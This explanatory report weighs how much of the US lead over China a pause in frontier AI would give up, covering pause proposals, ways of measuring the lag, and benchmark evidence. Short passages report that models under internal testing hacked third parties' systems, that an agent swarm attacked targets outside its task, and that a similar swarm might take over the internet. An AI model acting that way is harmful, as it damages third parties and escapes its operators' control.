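# How long a lead over China a Western pause in frontier AI would give up

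## The proposals to pause and the objection about China

A pause in frontier AI development is a complete halt, for a stated time, in developing AI models more capable than those that exist. Frontier models are those at or near the highest general capability any developer has reached at a given date. US companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the strongest ones, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are some months behind. Proposals to pause have come mostly from people worried that AI systems will escape human control. The most common objection is that China would keep going and take the lead.

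The dispute repeatedly uses a few technical terms. Benchmarks are standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. Compute is the processing power of AI chips, which developers use to train models, run experiments and serve users. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the leading US companies keep their best models closed. Distillation means training one model on the outputs or judgments of a stronger one.

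US and allied export controls limit sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee, Chhabra (2025) called access to those chips and machines the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

### The 2023 letter and the first replies

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter whose signatories included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover all the key developers. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

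Critics raised the objection about China within weeks, and no leading developer paused. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, replied that China would use the time. At a hearing of a Senate Armed Services subcommittee that April, Senator Mike Rounds said he thought stopping while competitors moved ahead was the greater risk. Jason Matheny, president of the research organisation RAND, said at the same hearing that a verifiable international pause would be nearly impossible to arrange.

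Some people who now want to slow down also thought the 2023 proposal was a bad one, for a reason unrelated to China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked what anyone would have done with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people very effectively, so Amodei thought that studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of later models.

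### The 2026 round

The idea of a pause returned in the summer of 2026, and this time many of its backers were people who build the models. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under internal testing had hacked third parties' systems. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, reports that the two companies stopped training their new models, strengthened their safeguards and then largely restarted.

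"Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July, was signed by 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Fortune (2026) named Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but it does not ask for a pause. "Automated" here refers to AI systems doing more and more of the work of building their successors. Pacing means running frontier research below its maximum speed, without stopping it, while existing models stay in use.

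The signatories themselves warned that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. They did not specify what the pacing tools would be. OpenAI backed the letter as a company, but its statement, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

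The argument reached a wider public in September. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, traced the month's debate to 8 September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. On the same day, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, raised the objection about China: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

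Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. Two developments had changed his mind about the pace of AI development. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because AI systems were helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, in one of the July incidents, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

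The essay proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access like that of its employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. The third step would be an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent that their compliance can be verified. Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training.

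Under the essay's rule on China, democracies can slow down only by the size of US companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, as Stefan Bauschard (2026) summarised it in *The Race to What?*. If they slow by more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He expected those projects to take the safety risks that US companies were trying to avoid and, if they survived them, to give China the means to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

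This rule is hard to reconcile with Amodei's hope that slowing down might give "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. In May, Commerce Department analysts had put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the US frontier, as reported in Axios' *AI+ Government*. If Chinese developers keep their speed, a delay of a year would more than use up that lead. Amodei proposed to widen it with tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and action against distillation. In a passage quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), he predicted that such measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". The plan therefore needs either effective controls or an agreement with Beijing to provide more than a few months.

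Karpf (2026) reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Musk both responded favourably. Karpf welcomed the warning about commercial races but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when the proposal came from the company that was winning.

The US government refused to pause. On 13 September President Trump played down the calls to slow AI, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Two days later Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium would cost the country its competitive edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. In the press, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) put the objection more bluntly. At the end of the month Trump gathered the heads of the industry at the White House. He and six AI companies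 signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) sets out principles for legislation, including "speed limits" on AI's improvement of itself. He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", and the first reason he gave was that authoritarian states must not build AI first. So the best-known advocate of slowing down accepts the objection about China as an argument against a full stop. He disagrees with Bessent and Johnson about whether the United States can give up some of its lead for the sake of safety.

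### How China answered

Chinese officials and commentators mostly ignored the question of speed and attacked the export controls. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. ABC News, in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), reported his reply and an editorial in which the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

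Two days later, the same newspaper extended the charge to both US camps. In Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Chinese experts argued that the executives who want to slow down and the officials who refuse both aim to contain China and keep US technological dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, thought the companies had grown nervous as Chinese models improved, and predicted that none of them would really slow down, though each wanted the others to. Xiang Ligang, an industry observer, had already pointed to a contradiction in Amodei's plan, which ultimately depends on Chinese cooperation but would restrict China's access to chips and is openly meant to widen the US lead.

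These statements appeared in a state-run newspaper and serve Beijing's case against export controls, but Xiang's point does not depend on who makes it. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised much the same question with the Associated Press, asking what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricts China's access to advanced compute.

### Four measures that people call a pause

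People have used "pause" and similar terms for at least four measures, which differ in what work they would allow to continue. Much of the public argument treats these measures as one.

The 2023 signatories wanted training to stop, and OpenAI and Anthropic briefly stopped theirs in July 2026. During such a pause, companies can still sell access to their existing models and buy more chips, so their revenue and compute can grow while their best model becomes no more capable.

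Companies could keep training models privately even if they stopped releasing them. The US government has already held back individual models. According to the Center for American Progress, it applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, which took them off the market for weeks, and had OpenAI agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. It has placed no such limits on Chinese open-weight models. The mtslive article *America First* suggests that US companies could coordinate to slow the public frontier and still keep their lead, since their internal progress need not slow much. It also cites researcher Gavin Leech's rough estimate of what lay behind Moonshot AI's latest model, and infers that a slower pace in the United States would probably slow open models elsewhere too. The article describes all this as speculation.

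A cap on research compute would limit how much processing power a company may use for experiments and training. The company could use its remaining chips to serve customers, and it could keep buying more. The cap is a form of pacing because it would slow progress without stopping it.

The last measure is to stop buying chips or building the data centers that house them. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez presented an Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. A ban on construction would stop the growth of US compute but let companies train and release models on the hardware they already have. In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic described compute as the most important ingredient of frontier models and the democracies' lead in it as substantial. If that is right, a halt to building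 would erode this lead, which a halt to training would leave intact.

| Measure | Training of stronger models | Use of existing models | Chip purchases and data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop training | Stops | Continues | Can continue |
| Stop release | Continues inside companies | Continues, unless the order covers models already on sale | Can continue |
| Cap research compute | Slows | Continues | Can continue |
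| Stop chip purchases | Continues on existing hardware | Continues, within existing capacity | Stops |

### The objection in four premises

Bessent's remark compresses an argument with several steps. Written out, it has four premises:

1. The United States leads China in frontier AI by some length of time.
2. A pause uses that time up.
3. China would not slow down as well.
4. A lost lead would be lasting and harmful.

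The first, second and fourth can be at least partly tested with numbers. The third depends on whether the two countries agree on the pause and can verify it.

Most of those quoted here agree that the United States leads, but they measure the lead in different ways. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a House committee, put the Chinese lag at "several months or more", whereas Global Times cited a performance gap of 2.7 percent from Stanford University's AI Index. A percentage on a test does not convert readily into months. Bauschard raised the more basic difficulty that a country can lead in benchmark scores and trail in robotics, manufacturing or the everyday use of AI, so any measure of "the lead" has to specify the area it covers.

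On the simplest reading of the second premise, a six-month pause shortens the lead by six months. That holds only if Chinese developers advance at the same rate whether or not US companies pause. They might slow down if part of their progress comes from distilling new US models or copying published methods. The kind of pause also matters, since a company that only stops releasing models may give up none of its lead.

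The fourth premise claims that the loss of a lead would last and that it would do harm. How long it would last depends on compute, chip production and the speed of recovery, all of which researchers can estimate. The harm is harder to quantify. Amodei's case rests on military dominance. Bauschard replied that drones also need minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers, and that an advantage in models may disappear with the next release. He also warned that if the US lead became overwhelming, Beijing could decide it was running out of time and act against Taiwan or the US AI effort.

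The evidence is weakest on whether China would also slow down. Bessent stated as fact that it would refuse, but he was making a prediction. Chan's testimony complicates the picture of a race, since he describes Chinese policymakers as aiming to spread AI through industry and public services rather than to reach AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across the board). That aim does not commit China to stopping when US companies stop, and Chinese developers could keep closing the gap even if AGI is not a national goal.

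There have been some openings. President Xi Jinping said in a speech this summer that AI must always remain under human control. Before the September talks with Washington, the state broadcaster CCTV published two conditions for discussing rules. The two sides would have to separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and the United States would have to show that any rules bind its own companies equally. The Center for American Progress saw this as a possible basis for negotiation, while conceding that either side could always find a way to reject a definition. The concrete result so far is modest. In September, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

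Both countries would also need a way to verify an agreement. Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any commitment on the pace of development, and Anthropic has begun working with them. For both countries to trust a pause, there would have to be a comparable way to see what Chinese developers are training.

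## What it means to be months ahead

When people say China is eight months behind the United States in AI, they may mean that the best Chinese model today is as good as the best US model of eight months ago. They may also mean that Chinese developers will need eight months to match today's best US model. The two figures often differ, and how long the United States could pause without losing its lead depends on the second, which is a forecast.

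### Backward-looking and forward-looking gaps

The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader first had the capability that the follower has now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the capability that the leader has now. In symbols, let u(s) be the date on which US developers first reached a capability score s, and c(s) the date on which Chinese developers reach it. If the best US score today is U and the best Chinese score is C, then:

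backward-looking gap = today − u(C)

forward-looking gap = c(U) − today

Measuring the backward gap requires only dates already on record, but the forward gap has to be forecast because one of its dates is still in the future. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, notes that people who talk about the gap usually mean the backward one, since the forecast depends on assumptions about compute, talent and how much AI helps with its own development.

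Suppose the United States is six points ahead of China on some capability scale and both countries improve by one point a month. US developers passed the current Chinese level six months ago, so the backward gap is six months. Chinese developers will reach the current US level in six months, so the forward gap is also six months. If US developers instead improve by 1.5 points a month, with the same six-point lead, the backward gap falls to four months and the forward gap stays at six. When both speeds are constant, the backward gap is the lead in points divided by the leader's speed, and the forward gap is the lead divided by the follower's speed.

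Acceleration can also make the two gaps differ. If the follower repeats the leader's whole history after a fixed delay, including any speed-ups, both gaps equal that delay. But suppose the leader doubled its pace three months ago and the follower did not. The lead has grown from six points to nine, so the follower needs nine months to cover it. The backward gap is still six months, because the leader passed the follower's present level before speeding up. If instead both sides double their pace today, while the lead is six points, the forward gap shrinks to three months.

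| Leader's pace (points a month) | Follower's pace | Lead today (points) | Backward gap (months) | Forward gap (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 1, then 2 for the last three months | 1 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| 1, doubling today | 1, doubling today | 6 | 6 | 3 |

If the speed-up that Amodei saw in the summer of 2026 happened only at US companies, a backward gap measured that autumn would understate how long Chinese developers need to catch up.

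A pause holds U fixed. The overtaking time is the time from the start of a pause until the follower's best model equals the leader's. If the pause does not change Chinese developers' speed, the overtaking time equals the forward gap on the day the pause begins.

The backward gap would mislead anyone tracking it during a pause. If the US side stops in the parallel-lines example, Chinese developers will have closed half the distance after three months and will need only three more to catch up. But US developers first reached the level China has now reached three months before they stopped, which is six months ago. The backward gap therefore stays at six months until the two countries draw level.

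### Putting models on one scale

Both definitions assume a common scale of capability. A single benchmark cannot provide one for long, because the best models soon score close to 100 percent and the benchmark no longer separates them. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines results from 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which can be used to compare two models even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

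The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has one number, its capability C. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope sets how fast the score rises around that point. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so nobody decides by hand that one test is harder than another. The fit does not use release dates or computing power. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch sets it by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

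A gap in percentage points has no fixed length in months because benchmarks have different slopes. In Epoch AI's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. To go from 20 to 80 percent, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the same 60 percentage points take two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI. The 2.7 percent performance gap that Global Times cited could likewise be a short or long lag.

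Rating points don't measure time either. Chess-style ratings represent the odds of winning, and in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a 400-point difference means ten times the odds of solving a task.

Converting a lead from ECI points to months requires dividing it by a rate of progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) did this with the index's original units in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index. The ten best models lay within about 0.2 units of each other and the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, so they judged that the leading companies were probably a few months apart. Their 95 percent interval for the rate was 0.45 to 0.67, which makes 0.2 units equal to between 3.6 and 5.3 months. The period used to measure the rate matters more than this uncertainty. Before reasoning models, which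 work through a problem step by step before answering, the frontier gained only 6 ECI points a year, so a seven-point lead equalled 14 months then and equals six now.

Converting a lead from points to months is rough even when the rate of progress is known. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be almost seven months. The measured lag was shorter because the frontier moves in jumps. It rose faster than its long-run trend between December 2025 and April 2026, so a large lead in points built up in a short time.

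The larger simplification is measuring a model's capabilities with a single number. Ho and colleagues wrote that one number "of course" cannot cleanly capture them, but used one because they wanted to test the simplest version. It works fairly well, as the fitted values account for about 81 percent of the variation in results on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The errors follow a pattern, with Claude models beating their predicted scores on a coding test and falling short on a test with images. Epoch AI also cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them harder for benchmarks. If so, the index understates the distance between open-weight and closed models, which directly affects the comparison with China.

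### Brackets and trend lines

Nobody can observe capability rising along a smooth curve, because developers release models only every few weeks or months. A new Chinese model rarely scores exactly the same as an earlier US one, so analysts estimate the lag either by bracketing it between the US models that score just below and just above the Chinese model, or by fitting trend lines.

The lag can be bracketed with two record-setting US models, the last to score below the Chinese model and the first to score above it. US developers passed the Chinese model's level at some point between those two releases, so the time from each one to the Chinese model's release gives an upper and a lower bound on the lag. Some trackers report only the lower bound. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the release of the earliest closed model with at least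 the same score. By that rule, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which matched GPT-5.4, was 3.4 months behind in June 2026. The best closed model at the time scored 60 on the same index, against GLM-5.2's 51, and yaroslavvb warns that the 3.4-month figure does not measure the distance to that frontier.

Epoch AI repeats a similar calculation for every day since 2023, counting scores within one point of each other as equal. Measured this way, the lag grows by a day each day until a Chinese release cuts it, and a single release can cut it by months. On 15 July 2026 the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, and by Epoch AI's scores US developers had passed its level seven to eight months earlier. Moonshot released Kimi K3 the next day, and the lag dropped to about five months.

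A bracket is based on actual models and their release dates, and it shows a breakthrough immediately. But its width depends only on the time between US releases, and it treats the scores as exact. It can also shift by months because one company released a model early or late.

The alternative is to fit a line through each country's record-setting models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. scaling01 prefers this method because it treats both countries alike and shows whether the gap is growing. Of the two methods, only this one yields a forward gap, because a line can be extended into the future. However, the analyst has to choose the shape of the curve, and a smooth curve hides sudden changes of pace. scaling01 counts one or perhaps two such changes in about five years, when reasoning models arrived in 2024 and when models that act as agents arrived in late 2025. A single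 release can also change a line's slope. In scaling01's fit, Anthropic gains 25 ECI points a year with Claude Mythos Preview included and 18 without it.

### A worked example: Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. By its own figures, the model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three US models were less than two months old, so at face value the gap had nearly closed. scaling01 objected to the choice of tests. Twenty-four of the 35 measured vision or agent tasks, and none covered cybersecurity, long documents or serious mathematics.

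Epoch had not yet published an ECI score for Kimi K3, so scaling01 computed a preliminary one from the available benchmark results. It came to 155.53, with a 90 percent interval from 153.87 to 158.21. That put the model just above GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI released on 5 February, and below GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. Those releases came 161 and 133 days before 16 July, which puts the gap at 4.4 to 5.3 months. The fitted trend lines gave a backward gap of 6.1 months.

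To measure the forward gap, scaling01 used Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on 7 April, as the US frontier. Mythos had no official ECI either, so scaling01 estimated it at 161 from Anthropic's own version of the index. The Chinese trend line reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, eleven months after the launch.

| Measure in scaling01's analysis | Months | 90% band |
|---|---|---|
| Backward gap, bracket | 4.4 to 5.3 | not given |
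| Backward gap, trend lines | 6.1 | not given |
| Forward gap to Mythos, Chinese trend | 11.0 | 8.7 to 14.4 |
| Forward gap to Mythos, Moonshot's own trend | 8.6 | 7.1 to 10.6 |
| Forward gap to Mythos, Z.ai's own trend | 8.8 | 6.6 to 12.5 |

The forward gap is longer than the backward gap because the Chinese line is less steep. It rises from 155.5 in July to 161 the following March, or about 8.5 points a year, against 14 for the US frontier. thezvi noted in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary score was exactly on the Chinese line.

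However, the eleven months run from April, and more than three of them had passed by July. If US developers had paused on the day Kimi K3 appeared, with Mythos still their best model, China would have caught up in a little under eight months on the same line. Applying a forward gap to a pause therefore requires checking the date from which the analyst counted.

The range of 8.7 to 14.4 months also understates the uncertainty, because it fixes Mythos's score at 161, while scaling01's own interval for that score was 158 to 166. At 8.5 points a year, the forward gap would be roughly 7 months with a score of 158 and 18 months with a score of 166.

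The choice between a national trend line and a company's matters about as much. Moonshot and Z.ai have both been improving faster than the Chinese frontier as a whole, and their lines reach 161 in December 2026. A country's frontier is the best result any of its companies has achieved so far, so it cannot rise more slowly than its fastest-improving company forever. But an analyst who chooses the steepest lines after the fact may be choosing companies that were lucky, a possibility scaling01 also raises.

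Using data of 1 September, Epoch AI later scored Kimi K3 at 157.33, which is 1.8 points above the preliminary figure but within that figure's interval. The US models' scores had also changed, but Kimi K3 still fell between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, so the bracket is unchanged. Its distance to Claude Fable 5 grew from about 4.5 points to 5.2. Epoch refits the whole index when new results arrive, so scores from different dates can't be compared directly. Looking up the old 155.53 in the September table would wrongly place Kimi K3 below GPT-5.3 Codex and give a lag of 5.3 to 7.1 months.

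The bracket also leaves out uncertainty in the scores. In the September data, Epoch's 90 percent interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.74 to 159.70. With the US scores held fixed, the lag could be anything from just under three months to almost eight.

The choice of index changes the result even more. On the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, scaling01 found a bracket of only 1.2 to 1.6 months and a trend gap of 2.9 months. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of that index, and Kimi K3 is strong at both. scaling01 regards the index as a measure of everyday usefulness. The ECI seems the better guide to the general lead that a pause would put at risk, though a reader who cares mostly about commercial software work might reasonably prefer the Intelligence Index.

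### Where one number is not enough

Kimi K3 was ahead of every US model in web page design but far behind some of them in hard mathematics. It ranked first for web page design by human preference, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631, as reported in The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, it scored about 39 percent, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic came close to 90. scaling01 found that it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, on FrontierMath. Kimi K3 therefore had no lag in web design and a lag of more than seven months in hard mathematics. The ECI averages over such differences, and it omits the web design result because it accepts only scores between 0 and 1.

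Epoch publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. Chinese models are not the only ones with uneven profiles. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) describes one in Anthropic's models. Epoch scales every index to rise at the general pace, so the indices can't be used to tell whether one field is advancing faster than another, but they can be used to measure the lag in each field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones at four months in general capability and six to seven in cybersecurity. The cybersecurity lag is therefore the relevant one for someone who opposes a pause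 for fear of Chinese cyberattacks, and Chinese developers would overtake a paused frontier on different dates in different fields.

Neither definition includes cost. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.8 on its index at about half the average cost per task ($0.94 against $1.80). On long office assignments, however, Kimi K3 cost more to run than Opus 4.8 and took almost an hour per task, though it nearly equalled Fable 5, with 1,543 points to 1,574, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026).

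According to scaling01, how many copies of a model each side can run and how fast also matter in a race or a war, so the US may have a large advantage even when scores are equal. To account for this, the definition could count from when US developers first offered the same score at the same cost. That would require prices and running times for every earlier model, and a developer's price may not reflect its costs.

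In Epoch AI's September data, Kimi K3 scored above every model that Google, xAI and Meta had released by its launch date, so only OpenAI and Anthropic held the US lead. If Anthropic alone had paused in July, the United States would have given up little, because OpenAI would have kept raising the US frontier from almost the same level. If both had paused, the leading US company still working would have been Google, whose best model scored nearly eight points below Fable 5 and almost three below Kimi K3. Until Google caught up, the United States would have lost as much of its lead as if every US company had paused.

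## Lags between released US and Chinese models

Chinese AI models have been an average of seven months behind US ones since 2023, according to Epoch AI, as measured by the ECI. The lag has ranged from four to 14 months. Other measurements from 2026 range from about eight months to almost nothing, and one model received both estimates. All of these measurements compare released models, and nearly all give the backward-looking gap. They differ mostly because they use different tests, and partly because they were taken on different days.

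### The lag since 2023

The 14-month maximum lag followed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. No Chinese model passed GPT-4's score of 126 on Epoch AI's scale until May 2024. Yi-34B, which the Chinese start-up 01.AI released in November 2023, scored 117.

Epoch AI does not name the pair of models behind the four-month minimum, but two Chinese releases from 2025 fit it. DeepSeek-R1 came out on 20 January, 130 days after OpenAI's o1-mini. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking came out on 25 July, 122 days after Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each Chinese model scored higher than the US model it is paired with here but lower than the next US record-holder, which was already on sale.

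R1 scored 139.3 on the ECI, above o1-mini's 136.6 but below the 142.7 that Epoch AI gives for o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model. R1 had caused alarm in the United States because it seemed to match o1. The 90 percent intervals for R1 and o1 barely overlap, so a tie is possible but unlikely. Since o1 was only five weeks old when R1 came out, R1 was between one and four months behind. The 3.4-point gap between them equals about three months of progress at the frontier's usual 14 points a year.

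Chinese developers' scores then stalled for the rest of 2025. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 145.3 in July, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking 145.1 in November and DeepSeek-V3.2 144.6 in December. Over the same months the US record rose from 146.8, which OpenAI's o3 had set in April, to 154.0 with Gemini 3 Pro in November. At the end of the year, Epoch AI noted that no Chinese model had surpassed o3, by then more than eight months old.

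The lag shrank again in early 2026. In the scores Epoch AI published in May, Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January, scored higher than o3, and Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6. The first US model to score above 151.6 was Gemini 3 Pro, released five months before Kimi K2.6.

| Chinese model | Release | US models just below and just above it | Lag on release day (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
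| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | o1-mini, o1 | 1.1 to 4.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25 July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro (above) | at least 5.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 |

Most of these lags are shorter than the seven-month average because they are for the day of a Chinese release, when the lag is lowest. Suppose Chinese developers set a new record every six months and are five months behind each time. Just before the next record they will be eleven months behind, and their average lag will be eight months. Newspapers usually report the lag when a new Chinese model appears, but a pause could begin on any day, so the average is a better guide to the lead US companies would have at the start of one.

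The series also changes when Epoch AI recalculates the scores. In December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored more than two points below o3. By May 2026, recalculation had narrowed the gap to 0.8 points, which counts as a tie under Epoch AI's one-point rule. By the revised scores, DeepSeek had already caught up with o3 in December.

### Chinese models and open-weight models

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by four months, measured from January to May 2026. This is separate from the estimate of China's lag behind the US. The two are related because most leading Chinese models are open-weight. But the open-weight group also includes US models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma, and excludes Chinese models available only as a paid service, such as Qwen3-Max.

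The open-weight estimate also uses a different statistical rule. Epoch AI resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index for each sample, instead of applying the one-point rule. An open model counted as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. This test is generous, because a model can pass it even if it is probably the weaker of the two. If the open model's best estimate had to be strictly higher, the average lag would be six months.

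The average gap between US and Chinese models is 8 points, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI compares it with the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. On the same data, the lag is four months, six months or more than eight, depending on how it is defined. Epoch AI earlier estimated a lag of three months for open models from January 2023 to October 2025, less than half the average lag between US and Chinese models over nearly the same period. Meta's Llama models probably account for much of the difference, since they are American and were among the best open-weight models in 2023 and 2024.

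The national figure is the right one for estimating how a US pause would affect the race with China, while the open-weight figure is better for assessing what criminals can download.

### Government tests

The most careful test of a single Chinese model comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and concluded that it was about eight months behind the frontier, with overall performance similar to GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

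CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were held-out tests, whose questions are not public, so developers can't train models on them. These were ARC-AGI-2, a partly private set of visual puzzles, and PortBench, CAISI's own test of whether a model can rewrite a program in a different programming language.

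To combine the results, CAISI used a formula like Epoch AI's but without the slope, so every task is assumed to separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply. CAISI weighted each field equally and converted capability into chess-style ratings, on which 200 more points triple a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rating was 800, Opus 4.6's was 999 and GPT-5.5's was 1,260. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released one day before DeepSeek released V4, therefore had more than twelve times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

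The individual results explain how DeepSeek could report a lag of two months and CAISI one of eight.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics contest) | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics contest) | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 81% | 74% | 7 |
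| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles, partly private) | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| PortBench (programming, private) | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking tasks) | 71% | 32% | 39 |

DeepSeek's model and GPT-5.5 are almost level on well-known public tests. On the two held-out tests and the hacking tasks, DeepSeek's model solved about half as many tasks as GPT-5.5, or slightly more. DeepSeek may have trained its model with the public tests in mind, or the public tests may be too easy to separate the two models. Both probably contribute, but CAISI's results don't show how much each does, because the held-out tests are also the harder ones.

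CAISI has an institutional stake in how US and Chinese models compare. According to NIST, the standards agency that houses it, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and assess the state of international competition. However, CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, so it could not select tests according to whether they favored US models. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score to check that it had set the model up correctly.

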